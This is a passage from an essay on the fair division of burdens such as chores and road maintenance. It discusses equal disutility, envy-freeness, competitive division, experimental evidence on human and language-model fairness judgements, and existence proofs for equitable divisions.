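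Equal disutility is also easier to check than envy-freeness. For a division among ten people, it takes ten numbers rather than 90 comparisons, each of which depends on one person's view of another's tasks. The ten numbers also show who is worst off and by how much, but they are an advantage only if people trust them. Experiments have tested which standard people favour when the standards conflict, but a group still needs reasons it can give to whoever loses out.

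### Levelling down

A familiar objection to equality is that we can achieve it by making people worse off. Parfit (1995) named this the Levelling Down Objection in *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would then be in one way good, even though it would not help people already blind. Parfit notes that many people find this absurd.

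Something similar can happen with tasks that nobody can split. Suppose two people rate four such tasks like this.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 30 | 5 | 55 |
| Second person | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

If the first person does a and c and the second does b and d, they bear disutilities of 15 and 20. The only exactly equal divisions give them 40 each or 60 each. Requiring exact equality would remove the five-point gap but at least double each person's disutility.

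The objection has much less force when tasks are divisible. The sliver argument shows that we can always close a gap by helping the worse-off person, so there is always an equal division that is also Pareto optimal. A group that chooses such a division never makes someone worse off without benefiting anyone else. By contrast, equality among the guests who cared only for icing or only for sponge might require throwing sponge away.

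Adding a second value in this way makes someone what Parfit calls a pluralist egalitarian. Pluralists can say that having half the people at 199 and half at 200 is better than having everyone at 150, because the gain outweighs the slight inequality. Parfit (2012) doesn't think this fully answers the objection. He argues that we should also reject a theory for making implausible claims about which facts make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are sensible. A pluralist still has to say that 40 each is in one way better than 15 and 20.

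Another reply better suits people who draw up rotas. It treats equality as something a distributor owes to people, rather than as a good feature of the world. Parfit points out that on such a view, we can hold that there is a reason to remove inequality only when doing so benefits the people who are worse off. Levelling down then has nothing in its favour. However, the view may give us no reason to correct inequalities that nobody caused, as in Parfit's example of a gust of wind that scatters resources unequally. This limitation doesn't affect night shifts, because a manager assigns them.

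We could also drop equality and give priority to people who are badly off. On Parfit's Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off. Parfit compares badly off people to people at high altitudes, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

This view often favours the same changes as equality, but it may stop sooner. Ana starts at 10 and Ben at 40, and each bit of task two that moves from Ben to Ana adds 2.25 times as much to her disutility as it takes from his. At first Ben is much worse off, so we might think the change worthwhile. As their burdens get closer, the case for giving extra weight to his relief weakens, but the ratio stays the same. If we minimise the sum of the squared disutilities, for example, we stop when Ana bears 16.5 and Ben bears 37.1. Only absolute priority for the worst-off person,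 as in leximin, takes us to 30.8 each.

I think this is a harder problem for equality than levelling down, at least when tasks are divisible. Someone who defends the last part of the transfer has to argue either that the gap itself matters or that the worst-off person should get priority no matter how much it burdens the others.

### Expensive tastes

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a wealthy man deciding how to divide his estate among his children, one of whom is blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. Making the children equally well off would take extra money for the blind child, which seems right, but also for a child who needs champagne to be as happy as others are with beer, which doesn't. A similar problem arises with burdens when one person finds all work burdensome. Equalizing raw disutility gives that person less work and gives more to people who mind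 work less.

Normalising removes that advantage, but someone who tolerates a task more easily can still end up doing more work. Suppose Ana came to dislike the two tasks equally, rating them at 50 each instead of 10 and 90. She would then do 10/11 of task one and none of task two, instead of all of task one and 3/13 of task two. Her burden and Ben's would both rise from 30.8 to 45.5, even though she would do less work and Ben's feelings haven't changed.

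Dworkin's deeper objection is that ratings can reflect people's beliefs about what makes a life valuable rather than how their lives go. Jack and Jill have the same resources, similar work and about the same enjoyment from day to day. Jack thinks any busy life is valuable, while Jill has demanding standards and rates her own life low. Dworkin sees no reason to move resources from Jack to Jill, because they differ only in their beliefs. Similarly, a housemate who thinks scrubbing floors is beneath him may give it a high disutility rating even if he finds it no more tiring or unpleasant than the others do.

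Dworkin also considers asking each person to compare their life with the best or worst life they can imagine, which resembles normalising. He rejects this too. Jack might believe that with unlimited resources he could explain the origin of the universe, and so see his present life as a small fraction of what it could be, but that gives him no claim on Jill. Most people have a fair idea of what doing all the housework would be like, so Dworkin's objection seems weaker for a list of chores than for a whole life, though it still applies to the housemate who is too proud to scrub.

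One reply is to count only some dislikes. A group could make allowances for a bad back or a phobia, but not for cultivated fussiness. Some egalitarians base the distinction on choice, so that people bear the burden only of tastes they are responsible for. *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (Kaplow, 2020) mentions Richard Arneson's related proposal to equalise people's opportunities for welfare instead of welfare itself.

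Drawing such a line requires some prior idea of what people can fairly expect. Dworkin makes this point against proposals to equalise what people can reasonably regret. He argues that we can't tell whether a regret is reasonable without already knowing what a fair share would be, and then it is that idea of a fair share that determines the division. A group dividing chores can accept some circularity if its members agree on the obvious cases, but it shouldn't expect to settle the others with the figures.

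People can also be too easily satisfied. A Prospect review of Dworkin's later book, *Sovereign Virtue*, recalls Amartya Sen's observation that men generally learn to expect more from life than women, so it takes more resources to satisfy men to the same degree. Someone brought up to do housework without complaint may report little disutility and so be given more of it. Switching to envy-freeness doesn't solve this, because a person who has learned not to mind cooking won't envy anyone when she gets all of it.

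### Dividing burdens by notional wages

Dworkin preferred to equalise resources. According to course notes from Pomona College, he wanted a society's initial distribution of resources to pass an envy test, and thought an auction could achieve this. The Competitive rule, or *competitive division*, is closely related. For burdens, it uses a job market in which every task has a rate of pay and everyone has to earn the same amount, each in whatever way she minds least. The rates are set so that people's choices cover all the work exactly. The pay is only used to calculate the shares, so no money changes hands.

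Suppose Carla, Dev and Eva each have to earn 13, and that x pays 12, y pays 14 and z pays 13. Eva does z. Carla prefers y to x at these rates, because y gives her 2.14 points of disutility per unit of pay and x gives her 2.33. She does 13/14 of y, and Dev does x and the rest of y. Carla's disutility is 27.9, Dev's is 32.5 and Eva's is 30. Nobody envies anyone else, because every share earns 13, so each person could have chosen any of them.

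This method needs no common scale. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) show in *Competitive division of a mixed manna* that it also works when people like some items and dislike others, where equality in Pazner and Schmeidler's sense can be incompatible with Pareto optimality. Suppose one person gains 1 from gardening and loses 2 from cooking, while the other gains 1 from cooking and loses 2 from gardening. The only Pareto optimal division lets each do what they enjoy, so each gains 1. But any reference bundle of gardening and cooking that one of them values at 1 is worth less than zero to the other, so no single bundle is as good for each person as their own share.

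When there are only burdens to divide, the serious drawback of competitive division is that it can have several solutions. For example, Ana and Ben have three competitive divisions if each has to earn 100.

| Pay for task one | Pay for task two | Ana does | Ben does | Ana bears | Ben bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | Task one and 4/9 of task two | 5/9 of task two | 50 | 22.2 |
| 100 | 100 | Task one | Task two | 10 | 40 |
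| 120 | 80 | 5/6 of task one | 1/6 of task one and all of task two | 8.3 | 50 |

All three are envy-free and Pareto optimal, but Ana's burden is six times as large in the first as in the last. The first leaves her at her proportional ceiling and the last leaves Ben at his, so in each of them one person gains nothing from the difference in their dislikes. The equal-disutility division shares that gain. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* shows that it puts everyone strictly below the ceiling unless splitting every task evenly is already Pareto optimal.

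The same paper suggests two ways to choose among competitive divisions. With two people, we can take the middle one or the one with the largest product of disutilities. For Ana and Ben, the middle division gives disutilities of 10 and 40, while the one with the largest product gives 50 and 22.2. Larger groups can have many more competitive divisions. The paper describes a family of cases in which ten people dividing nine tasks would have 511.

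Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that with three or more people, any rule that always picks a single envy-free and Pareto optimal division of burdens is subject to sudden jumps. A small correction to one person's answers could then rearrange everyone's work, which doesn't happen with the equal-disutility division.

Competitive division has an advantage when people might misreport. Ben gained under the equal split partly by understating how much he minded task one, which he wasn't going to do. Changing his figure for a task he doesn't do leaves a competitive division competitive, unless the change is large enough to make him want the task. He can still gain by misreporting how much he minds the tasks he does, but the others can judge those reports more easily because they can see him doing the tasks.

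With three or more people, removing a task can make someone worse off under both equal disutility and competitive division, so someone may have a reason to keep an unnecessary task on the list. The same is true of every Pareto optimal rule that respects everyone's proportional ceiling.

### Matching the standard to the case

Bogomolnaia and colleagues call the proportional ceiling uncontroversial, and it is a sensible minimum requirement whichever other standard a group adopts. The choice of a further standard depends on what the group knows and what its members are likely to complain about.

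| Circumstances | Standard to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with equal totals and divisible tasks | Equal disutility with Pareto optimality | The division is also proportional and envy-free |
| A common unit that others can check, and complaints about who bears more | Equal disutility with Pareto optimality | It removes the gap without waste |
| Figures that the group expects to revise | Equal disutility with Pareto optimality | Small corrections lead to small changes |
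| Indivisible tasks, where exact equality would hurt everyone | Leximin | It helps the worst-off person without levelling down |
| No agreed scale, and people who can see one another's tasks | Envy-freeness | Each person can check it by her own dislikes |
| No agreed scale, divisible tasks and a way to choose among several solutions | Competitive division | It is envy-free and Pareto optimal |
| Tasks that some people enjoy and others dislike | Competitive division | Equality relative to a shared bundle may be wasteful |
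| Shares that have to stay private | Proportionality | Each person needs to know only her own share and the full list |
| Divisible tasks, and people who won't say what they dislike | An even split of every task | It is proportional and envy-free whatever they dislike, though often wasteful |

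## What people choose when the standards conflict

We can deduce what a group gives up by choosing one standard over another, but not which loss its members would mind most. Economists have studied this by giving people problems in which no division meets every standard. Their experiments use goods, so equality here means equal value instead of equal disutility. When exact equality is impossible, they count as equitable the division with the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off person.

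### Students as arbiters

In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) asked 267 economics and law students at the University of Bonn to divide goods among two or three imaginary people. Each of the ten problems listed what every good was worth to every person, and three also included some money. The students could throw goods away. Herreiner and Puppe told them there were no correct answers and asked for the division they considered fairest.

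One of the problems had these values.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

If person 1 gets D, person 2 gets A and B, and person 3 gets C, each has goods worth 45. But if person 1 gets A, person 2 gets B and C, and person 3 gets D, their shares are worth 48, 60 and 52. Everyone is better off and nobody envies anyone. Even so, 32.6% of the students chose 45 each, and only 28.1% chose 48, 60 and 52. Another 18.4% gave all three people their favourite good and threw B away, although person 2 could have had it without anyone else losing anything. The division with the highest total, which gives 20 to person 2 and 97 to person 3, was chosen by 7.9%.

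So about a third of the students levelled down. Some of them may not have noticed the better division, because there are 256 ways to assign or discard four goods among three people, and they may have stopped searching once they found one that gave everyone 45.

Support for equality varied a lot between problems.

| Most equal division | Students choosing it | Main alternative | Students choosing it | Advantage of the alternative |
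|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 48 | 70% | 49, 53 | 23% | One person gains and nobody loses |
| 45, 45, 45 (with money) | 55% | 45, 40, 50 | 13% | No envy |
| 45, 45, 45 | 33% | 48, 60, 52 | 28% | Everyone gains, and no envy |
| 45, 45, 45 | 26% | 47, 48, 43 | 26% | Pareto optimal, and no envy |
| 45, 45, 45 | 9% | 52, 48, 51 | 50% | Everyone gains, and no envy |

The problem that includes money is the cleanest test of equality against envy-freeness, because both divisions are Pareto optimal. The students could give five units of money either to the person with the least valuable share, which made everyone equal, or to the person who envied someone else's good. More than four times as many chose equality as envy-freeness. But only 9% chose 45 each when everyone could have at least 48 and the gap was only four points.

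Envy still mattered when two divisions were equally equal. In one problem, two divisions were both worth 40, 52 and 52 to the three people, but only one was envy-free. The envy-free division received 27.8% of the answers, and the other received 12.5%.

Law and economics students also answered differently. Among students who chose one of the two divisions that tied at 26%, 68% of the law students and 46% of the economics students preferred the envy-free one. There were only 51 law students, so the 68% figure is imprecise, but other groups may well have different views from Bonn's economics students.

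### Bargaining for money

Unlike arbiters, the participants in Herreiner and Puppe's (2009) *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* had a stake in the outcome, because they bargained over their own shares. The 204 participants, mostly students, worked in anonymous pairs or groups of three and exchanged offers and messages by computer. They had ten or twelve minutes to agree on each division and earned nothing from a round if they failed. The average payment was €9.

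In three of the problems for pairs, equality conflicted with envy-freeness. In one, the pair could choose shares worth 46 and 47, but the person with 46 would have valued her partner's share at 60. They could also choose shares worth 55 and 38, and neither would envy the other. Herreiner and Puppe counted 70 agreements across the three problems. Pairs chose the nearly equal division in 62 of them and the envy-free one in four.

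In three similar problems, the nearly equal division was also envy-free, and 66 of 70 agreements chose it. The difference between the two sets of problems is statistically significant, so envy had some influence, but much less than inequality. In the groups of three, 70% of agreements had the smallest possible gap, while 31% avoided envy or used money only to reduce it. Herreiner and Puppe conclude that envy-freeness is a secondary criterion that people use when simpler ones don't decide the matter.

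These results are weaker evidence for equal disutility than they appear, because the goods were letters on a screen that the experimenters converted into cash at the end. A participant with 46 units who envied a share she valued at 60 still earned almost exactly as much as her partner. The pairs were in effect choosing between equal and unequal pay, which is more like firms splitting a clean-up bill than housemates comparing how much they dislike a chore.

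Herreiner and Puppe suspect that laboratory experiments make it easier to compare different people's values. Each participant saw the other's values in the same units as her own, which almost never happens outside a laboratory.

### Equality at a price

In *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, Herreiner and Puppe (2009) looked more closely at how much value people would give up for equality. They had 192 participants bargain in pairs. The two bargaining papers share some data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

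In one problem, a pair could have 45 each, or one person could have 46 and the other 75. Of the 43 pairs that reached an agreement, 22 chose 45 each, 19 chose 46 and 75, and two chose a division worth 66 and 40. The screen listed the value of every bundle to both people, so those who chose 45 each are less likely to have overlooked the 46 and 75 division than people were to overlook the better option in the questionnaire.

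The stakes were tiny, however. At 24 units to the euro, the person who would have had 46 units gave up about four cents by insisting on 45 each to avoid a gap of 29 units, and her partner lost €1.25. We can learn little from this choice about what someone would do if equality required her to work an extra night shift every month.

Herreiner and Puppe suggest that many pairs started from the most equal division and moved to another if it made both people better off without creating too large a gap between them. The pairs' messages support this, because pairs often mentioned the equal split first even if they later settled on something else.

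The final agreements are less convincing evidence for the rule. It fits 92% of the agreements that pairs reached when they knew the payoffs, but in most of those problems the most equal division was already Pareto optimal, so the rule predicted equality. In the problem with 45 each, it allows either of the two popular answers. The rule would still be a sensible procedure for people dividing chores, especially if they agreed beforehand on how large a gap they would accept.

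Other pairs saw how each person ranked the bundles but not the values. They judged a division equal if both people got, say, their eighth choice. But when the most equal division by rank was wasteful, these pairs chose it only 3% of the time. Herreiner and Puppe conjecture that people accept a gap in ranks more easily because it may not mean a gap in money. If that is right, publishing everyone's exact points could make a group more likely to insist on equality even when an unequal division would leave everyone better off.

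### Recipients judging their own shares

Most people who receive a rota look first at their own part of it, while arbiters and bargainers consider the whole division. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) asked 150 online workers in the United States and Canada to imagine being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. Each worker judged ten shares. Some said whether each share was acceptable, while others chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate.

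The divisions satisfied envy-freeness, proportionality or weaker versions of these standards. The researchers didn't test equitable divisions, so their results can't show whether recipients would prefer them to envy-free ones. Workers' answers depended on the wording of the question. Those who judged whether a share was acceptable didn't distinguish significantly between envy-free and proportional divisions. Those who could swap shares were significantly more likely to be content with an envy-free division, which isn't surprising, since nobody gains by swapping under one.

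The workers also tolerated shares that fell slightly short of proportional. They accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of shares that needed one more item to be proportional, and Hosseini and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. This is encouraging for people dividing tasks that can't be split, who often have to settle for an approximation.

Self-interest was much stronger here than in the questionnaire. When workers knew the other pirates' values and could gain from a swap that would hurt someone else, they did so 72% of the time. When they could help someone else by making themselves worse off, they did so in seven of 41 cases. Some still objected to inequality unprompted. One wrote that divisions were unacceptable if "there was a large disparity".

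In two of Herreiner and Puppe's problems, the students had to imagine being one of the recipients, which barely changed their answers. But those students were proposing a division for everyone and had nothing real to gain. A group that wants to know which standard its members support would do well to ask them before they know which tasks they will get.

### Language models as arbiters

People already ask AI language models for advice on fairness. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, put each of the Bonn questionnaire's ten problems to four of these models 100 times. Newer models have since replaced all four. The table shows how often the answers met each standard.

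| | Equitable | Envy-free | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30.7% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 40.9% | 68.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 25.8% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 38.6% | 39.7% |

The students' row doesn't show that they preferred envy-freeness to equality, because most problems had only one equitable division but several envy-free ones. For example, the problem in which half the students chose 52, 48 and 51 had 28 envy-free divisions.

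The models differed from the students most on equality. In the problem where a third of the students chose 45 each, GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts and the other three never did. In the problem where 55% of the students used money to make everyone equal, GPT-4o did so 8% of the time, Gemini did so 2% of the time, and the other two never did.

The results changed when the models only had to choose from a list of four or five divisions. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. *Ethical Decision-making with AI* (Khanna, 2026) attributes this change at least partly to difficulty computing equal divisions. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o succeeded about 17% of the time and the others did worse.

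The models' explanations are consistent with this. They often described giving goods one by one to whoever valued them highly, which can produce a high total value or an envy-free division but rarely an equal one.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 rarely chose the equal division even when given a list of divisions, so difficulty with arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Gemini usually picked the division with the highest total. Two people who gave the same list to different models could therefore have received very different advice.

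In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) ran a much larger test on three models of the same generation, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used thousands of random problems and 4,835 real ones in which people had divided goods on Spliddit. They asked the models to divide the goods "fairly" and return only the answer.

On average, the models achieved 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value but did poorly on EF1. The most envious person typically valued her own share at only 17% to 36% of someone else's, even after one good was removed from that other share. Spliddit's method, which maximises the product of utilities, always satisfied EF1 and achieved 86% of the highest total.

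The models did better on EF1 with the real Spliddit problems than with the random ones. Describing the goods as heirlooms or company machines made little difference. GPT-4o and Gemini satisfied EF1 more consistently when Cookson and colleagues stated it as a mathematical condition without mentioning fairness. The researchers didn't measure equitability.

Asking for an answer without reasoning may have affected the results. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (October 2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on choosing who should receive resources. It reports that limiting the models to short explanations made their choices less equal and more efficient. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score, for instance, fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it could write only one sentence.

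Other tests show a preference for a different kind of equality. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (August 2026) gave medical dilemmas to eleven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. All of them favoured justice over the other principles of medical ethics, and most often interpreted it as giving everyone equal resources. Equal resources can leave people with very unequal burdens, as when Ana and Ben do one task each.

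*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) reported how seven models answered the pirate questions. The newest, GPT-5.6-Terra, agreed with the human answer 61% of the time. People judged a share acceptable 73% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6-Terra. All the models took more than 80% of the available swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half.

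Han and colleagues point out that a model negotiating for someone could therefore reject a division the person would have accepted. This matters most when tasks can't be split and only an approximation is possible. But this study didn't include equitable divisions either, so Hosseini and Khanna's figures for equality shouldn't be taken as a guide to newer models. For problems as small as those in the questionnaire, a short program can list every division and its payoffs, which avoids relying on a model's arithmetic.

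### Would people choose the same way with chores?

None of these experiments used chores, and there is reason to expect different answers with them. The 70% of students who chose 49 and 48 made the shares nearly equal by throwing away a good worth 5 to each person. With chores, the closest equivalent would be to invent extra work for the person with the lighter load, which people may find more objectionable than wasting a small good.

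Divisions that waste value through poor assignment do have a counterpart with chores. Instead of choosing between gains of 45 each and gains of 46 and 75, a pair could choose between burdens of 55 each and burdens of 54 and 25. The gap is the same, but insisting on equality now makes someone do 30 points' worth of extra unpleasant work. The bargaining experiments don't show whether half the pairs would still insist on equality.

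The theory also gives reason for caution. Leximin always produces a division of goods that is equitable up to any one good, but Freeman and colleagues show that its division of chores may not even be equitable up to one chore. They also tested algorithms on chore data from Spliddit, but such simulations can't show which results people would consider fair.

In a 2016 study of rent division described by Hosseini and colleagues, people found envy-free divisions significantly fairer when the divisions also made the worst-off person as well off as possible. This suggests that people care about comparisons between housemates even when nobody would want to swap rooms and rents. It doesn't show whether they want equality, because helping the worst-off person and closing the gap between housemates can lead to different divisions.

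They also cite a 2017 study by Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal of how people divided things such as rent, tasks and goods. People considered divisions they reached through discussion fairer than those Spliddit computed. In a later study, Lee and others found that letting people change a computed division made it seem significantly fairer, while explaining the method and its results did not. A group dividing chores may therefore do better to treat an equal division as a proposal that members can change than to spend a long time explaining why it is fair.

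## Dividing burdens that can be split

If we know how much each person minds each task, and the tasks can be split, a spreadsheet can find the best equal division. Finding it is harder when the burden is one continuous stretch, such as a road, and how much each person minds it varies along its length.

### Several divisible tasks

Suppose n people share m tasks. Write c_ij for person i's disutility for the whole of task j, and x_ij for the fraction of it that she does. We look for fractions that

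minimise t, subject to

- Σ_j c_ij·x_ij ≤ t for every person i
- Σ_i x_ij = 1 for every task j
- x_ij ≥ 0 for every person i and task j.

The first condition keeps everyone's disutility at or below t, and the second makes sure every task gets done. This is a *linear program*, a problem in which we minimise a linear expression under linear conditions. A group that wants to normalise needs to rescale everyone's figures before solving the program.

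Every solution gives everyone the same disutility, even though no condition requires it. If the smallest possible t is zero, nobody bears any disutility. If it is positive, we can extend the sliver argument to the whole group. Suppose one person bears less than t. Each person who bears exactly t must be doing part of some task they mind. Moving a thin enough sliver of that task from each of them to the person below t would leave everyone below t, so t would not be the smallest possible value. Therefore everyone bears exactly t.

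The solution is also Pareto optimal. If another division helped someone and hurt nobody, everyone would bear at most t, so it would also solve the program. But someone would bear less than t, and we have just seen that this can't happen in a solution.

For two people, we can solve the program by hand. We use the four tasks from the discussion of levelling down, where exact equality meant a disutility of at least 40 for each person because nobody could split a task. We order them by the ratio of the first person's disutility to the second's.

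| | c | a | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 10 | 30 | 55 |
| Second person | 30 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Ratio | 0.17 | 0.2 | 3 | 5.5 |

The first person takes tasks from the left until the two burdens are equal. After she takes c and a, she bears 15 and the second person bears 20. If she also takes a fraction s of b, the burdens are equal when 15 + 30s = 20 − 10s, so s = 1/8 and each person bears 18.75. Splitting b more than halves the extra burden required for equality.

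Larger groups don't need many splits either. Not counting the requirement that fractions be nonnegative, the program has n + m conditions, and a standard result guarantees a solution with at most n + m positive variables. One of these is t, and each task needs at least one person, so at most n − 1 variables are left for extra helpers. Five housemates with forty chores therefore need to share at most four of them. With so few shared tasks, the solution is a good starting point for rounding to whole tasks.

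Someone who distrusts the software can check that no lower t is possible. Solvers can report a weight for each person, with the weights adding up to one. The check multiplies each person's figures by her weight, takes the lowest weighted figure for each task, and adds these up. No division can have a weighted average burden below this total, and the largest burden is never below the average. In the example, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the lowest weighted figures are 1.25, 2.5, 7.5 and 7.5. They add up to 18.75, so t cannot be lower than that.

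### Why this fails for goods

For goods, we would maximise t while giving everyone a value of at least t. The solution can be unequal, as with the two guests who cared only for icing and the third only for sponge. The first two can't both get more than half of the icing, and Pareto optimality requires giving the third all of the sponge.

With goods, we help the people who have the least by giving them something they want, but the third guest has none of that to give. With burdens, we help the people with the most disutility by taking away something they mind, and they always have some of that. If two people mind only the first task and the third minds only the second, the third can do the first task and one of the others can do the second, so that everyone's disutility is zero.

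### A single cut

Suppose Freya and Gus have to maintain 10 km of road. Let c_i(a, b) be person i's disutility from maintaining the part between a km and b km. Freya lives at the start and minds the work more the farther away it is, with c_F(0, x) = x². Gus minds every kilometre equally, with c_G(0, x) = 10x. Each has a disutility of 100 for the whole road.

If Freya takes the first x km and Gus takes the rest, the difference between their burdens is

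f(x) = c_F(0, x) − c_G(x, 10).

At x = 0 Gus does everything and f is −100. At x = 10 Freya does everything and f is 100. Since f changes continuously, the intermediate value theorem guarantees a cut where it is zero. To find it, we solve

x² = 100 − 10x, so x = 5√5 − 5, or about 6.18.

Freya maintains 6.18 km, Gus maintains 3.82 km, and each bears 38.2.

If they swap ends, the cut stays in the same place but each bears 61.8. *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Nisan, 2017) proves that if two people have equal totals and each cares at least a little about every part, the equal cut is in the same place whichever end each person takes. The better order gives each person more when they are dividing cake and less when they are dividing a burden.

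The argument requires f to be continuous. If the road included a bridge that Gus rated at 30 and that only one person could maintain, f would jump at the bridge and might skip zero.

### Equal divisions for larger groups

The existence theorems for larger groups are mostly about dividing cake. Many also apply directly to burdens, because they assume only that values aren't negative. We can replace the values with disutilities, and the condition is still that everyone's figure is the same.

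Dubins and Spanier's proof uses a theorem by Lyapunov. For any division of the road among n people, a table can list every person's disutility for every share. Lyapunov's theorem implies that if several divisions produce such tables, some division produces the average of those tables. The proof averages the tables of the n divisions in which one person gets the whole road. In the average, each person's disutility for every share is one n-th of their disutility for the whole road, so some division has n shares that each person considers equally bad. If everyone has the same disutility for the whole road, this division is also equitable.

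The theorem puts no limit on how scattered a share can be. *Connected Equitable Cake Division via Sperner's Lemma* (Bhaskar, Sricharan and Vaish, 2024) quotes Walter Stromquist's warning that a player hoping for a modest interval may get "a countable union of crumbs" instead. In 1987 Noga Alon showed that n(n − 1) cuts are always enough, and sometimes necessary, to make n shares that everyone considers equal, so ten people might need 90 cuts.

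For Freya and Gus, two cuts are enough. Both consider the stretch from 2.5 km to 7.5 km to be half of the work, so one can take it while the other takes the two ends. Neither envies the other, but each bears a disutility of 50 instead of 38.2, because dividing the work into shares that everyone considers equal makes no use of the differences in what people mind.

A road crew would usually prefer one unbroken stretch. Equal divisions into such stretches, called *connected*, need only n − 1 cuts for n people, and one exists for every order in which the people could be placed along the road.

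Katarína Cechlárová, Jozef Doboš and Eva Pillárová proved this in 2013 using inverses of the value functions. They fix a level t and give the first person a stretch from the beginning of the road whose disutility to her is t. The second person continues from there until his disutility is also t, and so on. As t rises, the last end point moves along the road until it reaches the end. A person might not mind some stretches at all, so several end points can fit the same level, and a generalised inverse deals with this. If everyone minds every part of the road, each order of people has exactly one equal division.

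Yonatan Aumann and Yair Dombb argued that the possible positions of the cuts form a compact (closed and bounded) set, so some connected division must be best for the worst-off person. They showed that some equitable division is among the best by this measure.

If the order of the people along the road is fixed, no new cuts can make everyone better off than they are under an equal division. Suppose some did. The first person's stretch would have to end earlier than before. The second person's would then start earlier, so it would have to end earlier too. This continues to the last person, who couldn't be better off because her stretch would start earlier but still finish at the end of the road.

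Chèze (2017), in *Existence of a simple and equitable fair division*, gives a proof of less than a page using the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. By this theorem, if a continuous function on a sphere in n dimensions assigns n − 1 numbers to each point, and all of them change sign at the opposite point, then at some point they are all zero. Chèze takes a point (e_1, …, e_n) on the sphere, where the squares of the coordinates add up to one, and uses the squares as the lengths of the n stretches. He gives each person's figure for her stretch the same sign as her e_i, then subtracts the first person's signed figure from each of the others. At the opposite point, the lengths are the same but all the signs are reversed, so the theorem applies. Where the differences are all zero, everyone's figure is the same size.

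### When a longer stretch can be less bad

These proofs assume that everyone finds a stretch at least as bad as any shorter stretch inside it. But a crew might prefer a 3 km stretch that ends at a depot to a 2.8 km stretch inside it that ends on a hill with nowhere to turn round. Newer proofs cover such cases, as long as nobody finds any stretch pleasant.

Bhaskar and colleagues use Sperner's lemma, a result about labelled triangles and their higher-dimensional versions. With three people, every connected division in a given order corresponds to a point in a triangle, and at each corner one person does the whole road. We divide the triangle into many small ones and label each vertex with the person who bears the most there. Each corner then has a different label, and along the side where someone has no stretch, we can avoid using her label, so the lemma guarantees a small triangle with all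 three labels. As we make the triangles smaller, we approach a division in which all three people tie for bearing the most, so they bear the same amount. The method also works when one person's disutility depends on the others' stretches, for example because their repairs block her access.

Barman and Verma (2025), in *Fair Division Beyond Monotone Valuations with Applications to Equitable Graph Partitioning*, instead use a rule for adjusting the lengths. If x_i is the length of person i's stretch and c_i is her disutility for it, her new length is

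x_i + (average disutility − c_i)/γ.

Under the rule, people with above-average burdens get shorter stretches and the others get longer ones. The total length stays the same, and if the constant γ is large enough, no length becomes negative. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of lengths unchanged, and with those lengths everyone bears the average burden. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a group would reach this division by applying the rule repeatedly.

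Equality can be impossible if people disagree about whether the work is a burden. Hosseini, Sethia and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Almost Equitable Allocations*, give an example in which one person values every item at 1 and another values every item at −1. Splitting the items doesn't help, because if the first person takes a fraction s of each item, she gains s per item while the other loses 1 − s, so the two can't be equally well off.

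### Choosing the order

An equal division exists for every order, but some orders are much worse than others. Suppose Hana, who lives at the far end of the road, joins Freya and Gus. She minds the work more the closer it is to the start, with c_H(0, x) = 20x − x².

| Order from the start | Lengths of the stretches | Each bears |
|---|---|---|
| Freya, Gus, Hana | 4.14 km, 1.72 km, 4.14 km | 17.2 |
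| Hana, Gus, Freya | 2.68 km, 4.64 km, 2.68 km | 46.4 |

The second order gives everyone a disutility above the proportional ceiling of 33.3. Three people can be ordered in only six ways, but ten can be ordered in more than 3.6 million, so a large group can't try every order.

A simple procedure finds an order that keeps everyone at or below the ceiling. Each of the n people marks the point where the work from the start reaches one n-th of her total. The person whose mark is farthest along takes the stretch up to it. Everyone else thinks that stretch is at least one n-th of the work, so they think at most (n − 1)/n of it remains for the n − 1 of them. They repeat the procedure on the rest of the road. Freya's first mark is at 5.77 km, Gus's is at 3.33 km and Hana's is at 1.84 km, so Freya goes first. Gus's mark is farther along than Hana's in the next round, so he goes second and she goes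 last.

The group then keeps this order and moves the cuts until the burdens are equal. Everyone still bears at most 1/n of her total burden. If the equal burdens were higher than that, going back to the marked stretches would make everyone better off, but we have seen that no other cuts in the same order can improve on the equal division for everyone. A different order might still be better.

### Moving knives

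Brânzei and Nisan describe a procedure that finds the equal division for a given order. The first person slides a knife along the road from the start. Each of the others keeps moving her own knife so that her stretch is exactly as bad for her as the first person's stretch is for the first person. When the last knife reaches the end of the road, everyone stops.

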